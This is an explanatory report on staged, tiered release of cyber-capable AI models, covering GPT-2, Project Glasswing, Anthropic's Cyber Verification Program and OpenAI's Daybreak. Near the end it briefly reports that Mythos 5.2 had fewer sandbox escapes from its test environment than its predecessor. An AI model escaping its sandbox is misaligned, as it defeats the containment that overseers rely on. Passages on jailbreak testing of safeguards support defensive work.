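# Staged deployment of dual-use AI models to expanding sets of customers under security requirements

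## What staged deployment is and where the idea came from

Staged deployment is the practice of releasing an AI model to successively larger groups of users, with a decision before each step. In April 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and withheld it from its other customers. Anthropic named eleven of the recipients, including Apple, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and described the rest as organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the programme, gives the reasons. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and did not yet have measures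 that would reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs, so it gave access first to the people who repair software.

Mythos Preview is a dual-use model, meaning that its abilities can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term to science in general, where research with uses in healthcare or energy may also help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon. In software, the two uses are especially closely linked. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic never trained the model specifically to attack software. That skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which also made the model better at repairing flaws, so it was not a separate feature that Anthropic could remove.

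### Vulnerability, exploit, patch

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. Defenders and attackers both start by finding one. A defender reports it to the program's maintainers, who write a patch (a corrected version of the code) and send it to users. An attacker builds an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to steal data or take over the machine, for example. A proof of concept is partway to an exploit, because it triggers the flaw on demand but does nothing further with it. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks, treats analysis, proof of concept and exploit as three phases of increasing risk.

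A patch protects only the machines that have installed it, and attackers can find the flaw it fixes by comparing the old code with the new. Security people call a flaw that the maintainers do not yet know about a zero-day, and a published one that many machines still carry an N-day. The wait between the fix and its installation is the patch gap. Attackers used to need weeks to exploit a patched flaw. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, came 59 days after the relevant fix. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for the Firefox browser, and it built working exploits for eight of the flaws. The first took just under an hour, while users would have waited 18 days for the Firefox version containing that fix. The test ran on the browser's JavaScript engine alone, and a real attacker must still find targets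 and avoid detection, so a successful attack would take longer, but building the exploit used to be the slowest step.

This ability weighed heavily in Anthropic's decision. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, more than its ability to find them. When Anthropic announced the model, over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Defenders therefore need a head start, meaning time with an ability before attackers have something equivalent.

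### What a developer can stage

"Opening a model" covers several decisions, and a developer can take them separately:

- Who may use the model. The first users may be the developer's own staff, then a few vetted organisations, then many. The far end is general release, when any customer can have it. A scheme that gives vetted customers more than the public gets is a trusted access programme, and the levels within it are access tiers.
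- What the model will do for them. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Some are refusals that the developer trains into the model. Others are classifiers, separate programs that screen requests or answers and block or flag the dangerous ones. An approved customer may get reduced safeguards, so that a tester whom a bank has hired to break into its systems gets an answer where a stranger gets a refusal.
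- How they reach it. Under hosted access the model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud provider controls, and the customer sends requests through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Indirect access is narrower: the customer receives finished results from a product or service that runs the model and cannot prompt the model itself.
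- Whether they hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer. If anyone can download the weights, it is an open-weight model.

A developer can move far on one of these without moving on another. Permission alone may also be of little use. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the decision to make a system available from access to it, which depends on whether people have the resources to run the system, can operate it and can get something useful out of it. A small hospital with an approved account but no security staff, for example, would gain very little.

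The decision to release weights differs from the others because the developer cannot reverse it. Under hosted access, every request passes through servers that the developer or its provider controls, so the developer can tighten a safeguard for everyone at once or close a single account. A downloaded copy is on someone else's machine. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says the new holder can copy it, modify it, train it further, host it and pass it on, all out of the developer's sight. The holder can also choose not to run the separate classifiers, and further training can weaken the model's refusals.

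OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it and Microsoft had detected state-linked hackers using two of OpenAI's hosted models and had disrupted their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without using OpenAI's systems. Closing an account prevents further answers, but the customer keeps the earlier ones, which matters more for a model that writes exploits than for one that writes emails.

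### GPT-2 and release by size

The first well-known experiment with staging was OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and phishing. It therefore published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

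OpenAI announced its plan for a "staged release" later, in May, and MIT Technology Review described it as a revision of the company's original stance. OpenAI defined the term as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with a pause after each stage to study the effects. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. (OpenAI's first posts put the two smallest versions at 117 and 345 million.) The full model followed on 5 November, under headlines such as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).

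OpenAI treated size as a proxy for danger because the larger versions produced coherent text more easily. Alongside the public releases, it shared the unreleased versions with outside researchers under legal agreements. By August it had four such partners, who were studying how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, how extremists might use the model, what biases it has, and how well software can detect its output. OpenAI said that misuse of the August version or a partner's findings could still change its plan for the final release.

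The results were mixed. When partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next version up and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small final rise as a reason to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

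That last finding is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI had released the weights and could not monitor what people did with them. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Delaying the release also did not stop others from building similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger language models. Staging may have prevented harm, or GPT-2 may never have been dangerous enough to need it, and the record fits both explanations. OpenAI completed the staged release partly to give the field an example of the full process.

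### From withholding files to controlling use

OpenAI changed its method with its next model, GPT-3. In June 2020 it offered the model only through an API, in a private test, and reviewed each customer's application before the application could go live. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: revenue, the cost of running such large models, and the ability to broaden hosted access over time and respond to misuse, whereas with an open-source model "access cannot be adjusted". Both commercial interest and caution were reasons to choose this design, so it is hard to tell from outside how much each influenced the decision.

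Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, supplied the theory in *Structured Access* (2022). The paper starts from the observation that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to escape the use controls.

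By this standard, GPT-2's release was not structured access. Shevlane classes it as selective disclosure, because OpenAI chose which files to publish but could not control them afterwards. Limiting model size was also a crude form of control, since the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses. He thinks the difficulty is general, because no amount of know-how lets people achieve only good ends. His example is a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its remarks were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online could use the full chatbot, and the rest could not run it.

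One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer, who may also have a product to sell. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say over how others use it. This answer depends on such outside rules existing, so the objection still largely applies where a company alone decides who gets a model.

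Irene Solaiman, of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, distinguishes six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), from least to most open: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks are harder for the developer to control. The second level fits the scale a little awkwardly, because it describes how access changes over time, while the other five describe how much access people have at a given point. A developer can stage a model while keeping it hosted throughout. It can also begin with hosting and plan to publish the weights later, as Stability AI did in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. In this field, leakage means that a restricted model, its abilities or its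 dangerous outputs reach people the developer has not approved.

### Release by customer group

The idea of staging by recipient dates back to at least 2021, when *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide which people and organisations should receive a model early. The board was meant to support auditing, since researchers who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. OpenAI's 2024 submission came closer to the present design. OpenAI suggested that if a model posed severe risks, the developer could notify infrastructure providers or limit API access before wide release, to give society time to prepare. It compared this to security researchers' custom of keeping a newly found flaw quiet until the maintainers have had time to fix it.

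Project Glasswing, the programme behind the April 2026 launch, put that into practice. The 2019 release of GPT-2 gave the public a small model first and a larger one later, whereas Glasswing gave a small group the strong model and then expanded the group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, announced about 150 further organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements before it gained access. People who downloaded GPT-2 did not have to show that their own systems were secure. The condition makes sense for a restricted hosted model because an outsider could get access by stealing a customer's poorly protected account.

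OpenAI used the delay in 2019 to study what GPT-2 might do, while the Glasswing partners were to use theirs to repair software, a job that lasts until users have installed the patches. The intended end point has also changed. GPT-2's staged release ended with public weights, whereas Anthropic says it aims to offer general access to models as capable as Mythos Preview, with safeguards precise enough to stop attackers without stopping defenders. In June 2026, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built such safeguards.

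## How Anthropic and OpenAI widened access in 2026

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI continued to offer its models to the public with safeguards, and relaxed those safeguards for people who verified their identity. Anthropic instead limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations it selected for Project Glasswing. By October both companies were sorting applicants into access tiers.

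| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | | Trusted Access for Cyber opens with GPT-5.3-Codex |
| April | Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations | Expansion to thousands of people and hundreds of teams; GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers |
| May | | Preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June | About 150 more organisations; Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing members | Stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber; security firms build GPT-5.5 into their products |
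| August | Mythos 5 inside a code-scanning product | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red; GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | |
| October | Three tiers, open to applicants | |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | |

### Anthropic: from chosen partners to applicants

In April, Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to subsidise the use of Mythos Preview in the first stage. Once the credits were used up, members would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to the model and $125 per million generated. Anthropic expected members to search their own software and open-source code for flaws, and to carry out penetration tests, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. Members would share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic would publish a report within 90 days.

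Anthropic planned to make later models of Mythos Preview's class generally available, but not Mythos Preview. It would first test their safeguards on a model from its less capable Opus line. Because the safeguards would also interfere with legitimate security work, security professionals could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program to have them reduced. For the next six months, Glasswing members used Mythos, while members of the Cyber Verification Program used the weaker Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards.

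On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, which would bring the total to roughly 200. It looked for places where an attack would do the most damage. The new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which were thinly represented in the first group, and included many vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new organisations could affect more than 100 million people each, but did not show how it reached that figure. The estimate is more plausible for a vendor than for a single hospital or water company, because one flaw in widely used software exposes all its users at once.

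Anthropic widened access mainly because it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the strongest tools. It had also found that members could discover flaws faster than people could verify, report and patch them, so it wanted to shift its support towards repair. The company said it had worked for several weeks with the first partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government before the expansion.

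A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two products built on one underlying model. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, with the cyber safeguards lifted and at less than half the earlier price. Under a new condition for both products, Anthropic would keep all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse.

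Anthropic changed its stated position on safeguards within a week. On 2 June it was still writing that the necessary safeguards did not exist, and on 9 June it called its own robust enough for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months earlier. As evidence for its safeguards, Anthropic cited an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model respond as if its safeguards were absent. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in brief initial testing.

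Anthropic did not explain what had changed in that week, but the design of Fable 5 suggests that part of the answer was a decision to accept less precise safeguards in order to release the model sooner. On 2 June the company had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5 had safeguards that Anthropic considered strong, but the company tuned the classifiers so broadly that they also caught some harmless requests, and it sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model. On average, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a classifier. The share would presumably be much higher for a security team, since its ordinary work is what the cyber classifier is designed to detect. Anthropic therefore still needed a trusted access programme for defenders after the general release.

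On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to both models under a US export-control directive. It later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

On 21 August, Anthropic widened access again, this time indirectly. It began using Mythos 5 to run the scans in Claude Security, its product for finding flaws in a customer's code, and any customer on its Enterprise plan could use them. It was also working with security companies to build the model into their tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user steer the model directly. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert cannot ask for an exploit instead. Indirect access let Anthropic extend some of the benefit to organisations it had not vetted for Mythos. It promised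 direct access to Mythos-class models later, through the Cyber Verification Program.

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share one set of weights but have different safeguards. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to certain US organisations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable 5.1 lets every customer look for vulnerabilities in source code, and the underlying model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on the company's cyber tests. Anthropic had earlier described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. So within five months of the Glasswing launch, the public could search code for flaws with a model at least as capable as the one Anthropic had first given to 50 organisations. The classifiers still blocked exploit development, the ability that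 had worried Anthropic most in April.

The two schemes merged on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1:

- Defense Access, for work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access, for organisations that carry out authorised attacks and develop exploits.
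- Specialized Access, for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with the US government taking part in each review.

In April Anthropic chose the launch partners for Mythos. In October an independent researcher with a paid Claude account could apply for access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the current guide for applicants, sets a two-day target for decisions on Defense Access. It limits users per organisation to 75 and 25 in the upper two tiers but does not limit the number of organisations.

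Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, its top tier. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, they did not have to apply again for current models. The tier therefore holds two groups admitted by different standards. Glasswing members got in because an attack on their software could be catastrophic. Operating critical infrastructure is not enough for a new applicant, which must show that it has authority to test critical systems and that the tier below blocks some of that work.

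Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The terms were much the same as in October, with vetted security teams and life scientists applying through separate verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the model found more vulnerabilities than its predecessor and was less likely to break out of its test environment. On 30 November Anthropic offered it to verified US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, Anthropic, 2026).

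### OpenAI: from identity checks to specialised models

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) addresses the problem that an honest and a hostile user may type the same words. Its example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a patch or a break-in. Safeguards based only on the request will therefore hinder some defenders. On 5 February, OpenAI opened a programme that also took account of who the user was. Users of GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for security work, could verify their identity to reduce this interference, and teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits. Its reason for the programme was that many capable models, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available, and it wanted defenders to have the best tools first. Anthropic would give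 a similar reason in June.

On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its own trusted-access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added tiers and reserved a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest ones. It had trained the model to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026), the company argued for granting access by objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could automate over time. It did not think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Because GPT-5.4-Cyber was more permissive, OpenAI first offered it to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It warned that they might not be able to use the model with zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no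 prompts or answers.

Two days later OpenAI named 17 participating companies in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026). Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) were also among the eleven partners Anthropic had named the week before, although the two labs' entry rules differed. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

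OpenAI released its next cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a narrower group. On 7 May it began a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, and advised most other security teams to use the ordinary GPT-5.5 with trusted access. The preview model was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but little more capable. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing. OpenAI expected to broaden access as it got better at verifying customers, limiting the model to approved uses and monitoring for misuse. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the underlying need as confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission.

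OpenAI had announced Daybreak, a broader name for its security work, in May, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026). On 22 June it replaced the preview with a version of GPT-5.5-Cyber that was more capable as well as more permissive. The new version succeeded 39.5% of the time on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with about 26% for GPT-5.5. Only trusted defenders could still use it.

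OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also let security companies build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their own products and services, which gave many more customers indirect access. OpenAI displayed the logos of 28 partners, from CrowdStrike to the accounting firm KPMG. It wanted to spread defensive tools beyond "the hands of a few", and said that the slow step was now patching vulnerabilities, not finding them. It had also set up trusted access partnerships with several governments. Anthropic took the same approach with Mythos 5 two months later, although OpenAI had let partners build in only its general model, not its specialised one.

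On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models, starting with GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests from the public. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, for vulnerability research, exploit testing and authorised attacks. OpenAI controls both tiers through identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations, and from 1 September it required every individual account to use a hardware security key. OpenAI said in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) that it made the changes because attackers would soon use AI at scale, in some cases with no human involvement.

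Days earlier, OpenAI had postponed its next model, Astra, after safety tests showed what the company classes as critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber, the less-restricted model it gave defenders, one level lower, at "High", under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for grading dangerous abilities.

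OpenAI later turned to customers who might qualify for access but could not afford much use. Its *Daybreak* page (OpenAI) offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. It invites interest from open-source maintainers, nonprofits, community banks, companies that run critical infrastructure, and governments at state and local level. The subsidy is ten times the credit Anthropic set aside for Glasswing, though the two sums cover different models, prices and periods.

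Anthropic's benchmark results for Mythos 5.2 also list an OpenAI model called GPT-6 Cyber. On a test of multi-stage attacks, GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but the two scores come from different tasks. OpenAI's Daybreak page refers to "GPT Cyber models" collectively and gives no release date or access terms for GPT-6 Cyber, so its place in the sequence is unclear.

### Selected organisations and verified people

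In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the thousands of people and hundreds of teams getting access from OpenAI with the roughly 40 organisations getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview (Anthropic's own figure was about 50). The comparison makes OpenAI look more open than it was, because most of those thousands were getting fewer refusals from models the public could already use. GPT-5.4-Cyber, the closer equivalent of Mythos Preview, went to a smaller vetted group whose size OpenAI did not publish.

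The companies also used different criteria to choose customers. Anthropic prioritised organisations whose software would cause the most harm if it failed, so scarce access went where one repair would protect many people. This left Anthropic to decide who mattered, and a competent researcher without a famous employer had little chance of access. OpenAI relied on checking applicants' identities. Identity checks treat small applicants more equally, and a company can automate much of the process, but they do not establish that someone has permission to attack a particular server. OpenAI acknowledged this in May when it listed the target and the authorisation among the things it needed to know.

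Mythos and Fable share the same weights, so Anthropic can widen or narrow a customer's permissions largely by changing the classifiers around the model. OpenAI took a similar approach in Daybreak Blue, but GPT-5.6 Sol still refused some requests after the outer safeguards were removed, because of its own training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to reduce these refusals. This gave it a separate model that it could keep for a smaller group, but required another round of training and testing.

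Each company then adopted part of the other's method. Anthropic opened applications to individuals and began checking identities, while OpenAI reserved its first GPT-5.5-Cyber preview for people protecting critical infrastructure. Their top tiers still differ. OpenAI accepts approved individuals into Daybreak Red, whereas Anthropic admits only organisations to Red Team Access. Daybreak has no separate tier corresponding to Anthropic's Specialized Access.

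### What had to be true before the next step

The companies set fairly concrete conditions for customers but were less exact about the conditions they set for themselves. Organisations that received Mythos Preview in June first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and from September individuals in Daybreak needed a hardware key.

In both April and June, Anthropic named one such condition for general release, that safeguards had to be good enough. It gave no measure in advance, such as how much expert testing a classifier had to withstand. It came closest in the Fable 5 announcement, where it accepted that it could probably never prevent every universal jailbreak and aimed to make any that remained so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. The bug bounty is evidence on that point. But until Anthropic made the release decision, outsiders had no standard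 for predicting or disputing it. For the June expansion of Glasswing, Anthropic explained why more defenders needed the model but published no test that the programme had to pass first.

OpenAI did have a threshold beforehand. Its Preparedness Framework dates from 2023 and affected at least one release, since OpenAI delayed Astra after rating it critical in August 2026. However, the framework grades a model's abilities and does not determine how many people should have access to it. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Cyber "High", but it offered GPT-5.4 to the public with safeguards and restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber to Daybreak Red. The difference was that GPT-5.6-Cyber was more permissive. On permissiveness, OpenAI had said in April only that its existing safeguards were sufficient for broad deployment of current models, and that more permissive models needed tighter control.

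OpenAI's May statement is harder to apply because it linked broader access to better verification, scoping and monitoring without saying how much better. When OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August, it was still working on improved monitoring, which it planned to introduce in the following weeks. The hardware-key rule took effect three weeks after the launch. OpenAI may have made some of the improvements between May and August, so it did not clearly break a promise. But it widened access before some of the added protections were in place, much as Anthropic released Fable 5 before it had the precision it wanted.

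In their announcements from April to August, neither company made a later step depend on the results of an earlier one. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had said that misuse or its partners' findings could change its plan for GPT-2. A similar rule in 2026 might have depended on how many of the reported flaws members had patched. On 8 October, two days after opening Mythos to applicants, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It responded by adding a programme for defenders of critical infrastructure and free scans for open-source projects. Whether that result favours wider access depends on why patching is slow. Wider access should shorten the queue of reports if maintainers lack tools for writing and testing patches, but it will lengthen the queue if they lack people to check reports,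 because more users will be searching for flaws.

Both companies relied most on the argument that others would soon have similar models. This can justify moving quickly, but it is not evidence that a developer is ready, because the pressure exists whether or not its safeguards work. Anthropic estimated in June that others would take six to twelve months, so its forecast can be checked between December 2026 and June 2027. Microsoft already has a specialised model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, and the news site Forkast reports that it scored 96% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities. In June, OpenAI had reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, the highest score it had measured from a single model at that point. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than building a complete attack, so the score alone does not show that Microsoft's model is comparable to Mythos. Google, which also develops leading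 models, was a customer itself, as one of the launch partners that received Mythos Preview in April.

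## How customers are selected and verified

By October 2026 an independent researcher could ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, so the company needed a way to judge applicants it had never met. OpenAI had faced the same problem since February. Both companies check applicants' identities and ask about their work. Anthropic publishes much more about what it accepts as proof, so its Cyber Verification Program is easier to follow from application to decision.

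### From application to decision

Most customers have no reason to apply to the programme. In its current guide, Anthropic tells people who review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts that the public models are enough. The programme is for people whose work the classifiers interrupt, such as those who need to confirm that an attacker could exploit a flaw.

An applicant first chooses a tier. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply as individuals, but only for Defense Access. Organisations on Anthropic's Team plan have the same limit. The two upper tiers require an Enterprise or API account.

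| Tier | Purpose | Who may apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
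| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An organisation applies through an owner or administrator of its account, using an email address at its own domain if it has one. Approval covers only that account, so an organisation with several accounts must apply for each one separately.

An outside company, Persona, then checks the customer's identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, digital IDs or employee badges. An organisation must give its legal name, address and business registration number, and the person applying on its behalf also needs a government ID. Persona stores the images, and Anthropic can consult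 the records when necessary, for instance to review an appeal.

The applicant then describes its security work and how it will use Claude, and accepts the programme's terms. Organisations also attest that they have the security controls their tier requires. This completes the application for Defense Access, but the upper tiers also require evidence of the applicant's record or authority.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check for itself, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough, and the name on the evidence has to match the applicant's name.

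Applicants get an email with a decision or a request for more information. An organisation that applies for a higher tier but already qualifies for a lower one can use the lower tier during the review. When Anthropic opened the three tiers, it aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days. It has since set separate targets, and says that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Specialized Access reviews take even longer because the US government takes part in each one.

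After approval, the organisation decides which of its employees get access. In Defense Access, an administrator can add people without a new application, and on a Team plan every user gets access automatically. In the upper tiers, the administrator can add only members of the team named in the application. Anthropic therefore checks the organisation and the applicant, but relies on the organisation to choose the other users well.

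### Evidence for the upper tiers

For Red Team Access, Anthropic distinguishes four kinds of applicant:

- An in-house red team, which attacks its own organisation's systems to test them, must prove that the organisation has a security programme. It can point to the part of its most recent annual report that covers cybersecurity, to an outside assessment of its security practice (a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report), or to a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. It names the team and its lead, gives a rough headcount, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs evidence of skill, which can be testers' certifications, published work or a redacted test report.
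- An established cybersecurity or penetration testing firm needs only one item in its own name. A testing accreditation such as CREST or CHECK is enough, as is full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association. The other options involve CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. The firm can be one of the bodies that assign them, or have a recent credit for finding a vulnerability that received one.
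- A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its testing services. It also needs at least two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. It has to supply all four.
- A government red team gives the same details about its staff, authorisation and skill as an in-house team, but does not have to document a wider security programme.

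A company that uses an outside testing firm cannot apply on the firm's behalf, so the firm must submit its own application. Matching one of these descriptions does not guarantee approval.

In-house and government teams must show that they have authority over what they attack. A testing firm's authority changes with each client, so Anthropic asks about the firm's record instead and requires a separate approval before the firm uses the model for clients. Specialized Access requires authority to test critical systems and a need that Red Team Access does not meet.

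### Published grounds for caution

In an earlier October version of the guide, Anthropic also explained why an organisation might not get access. It listed five considerations:

- The type of work. The programme is for defence, so organisations whose main business lies elsewhere may not qualify.
- Verification. Anthropic has to be able to confirm who the organisation is and what it does.
- The organisation's environment. This includes local law and regulation, the risk that someone diverts the model's abilities to another use, and the risk that someone compels the organisation to give them access. A government order to hand over an account would be an example.
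- The final customer. Anthropic takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on or repurpose the model's abilities.
- The tier. Requirements rise with the level of access.

An honest company that proves its identity could still fail selection because of the laws of the country where it works and what its government might do. Anthropic did not name the countries that concerned it or set a limit on military and police work. Government red teams can still join the programme through a separate route.

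The current guide no longer includes this list. Anthropic may still use the same criteria, but without the list, a new applicant would have more trouble working out why an application failed.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI has separate application routes for individuals, enterprises and governments. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier. Enterprises can apply for Blue or for Daybreak Red, the tier for offensive work. Any employee can start an enterprise application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. One approval covers both the API and ChatGPT. Organisations in Red need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

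OpenAI accepted approved individuals when it created Daybreak Red in August. It has since closed the tier to individual applicants, although some people may still have access as exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic now generally offer their tiers for offensive work only to organisations. Individuals get more access from Anthropic, because Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, whereas OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for anyone who has only Daybreak Blue.

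OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, their security skills, the defensive work they plan, the account they will use, and anything else it needs to verify them. When deciding what access to give, it considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Judging applicants by their value to the ecosystem could favour a vendor with thousands of customers over an equally competent tester with ten. This criterion also fits poorly with OpenAI's argument in April for objective criteria that it could automate.

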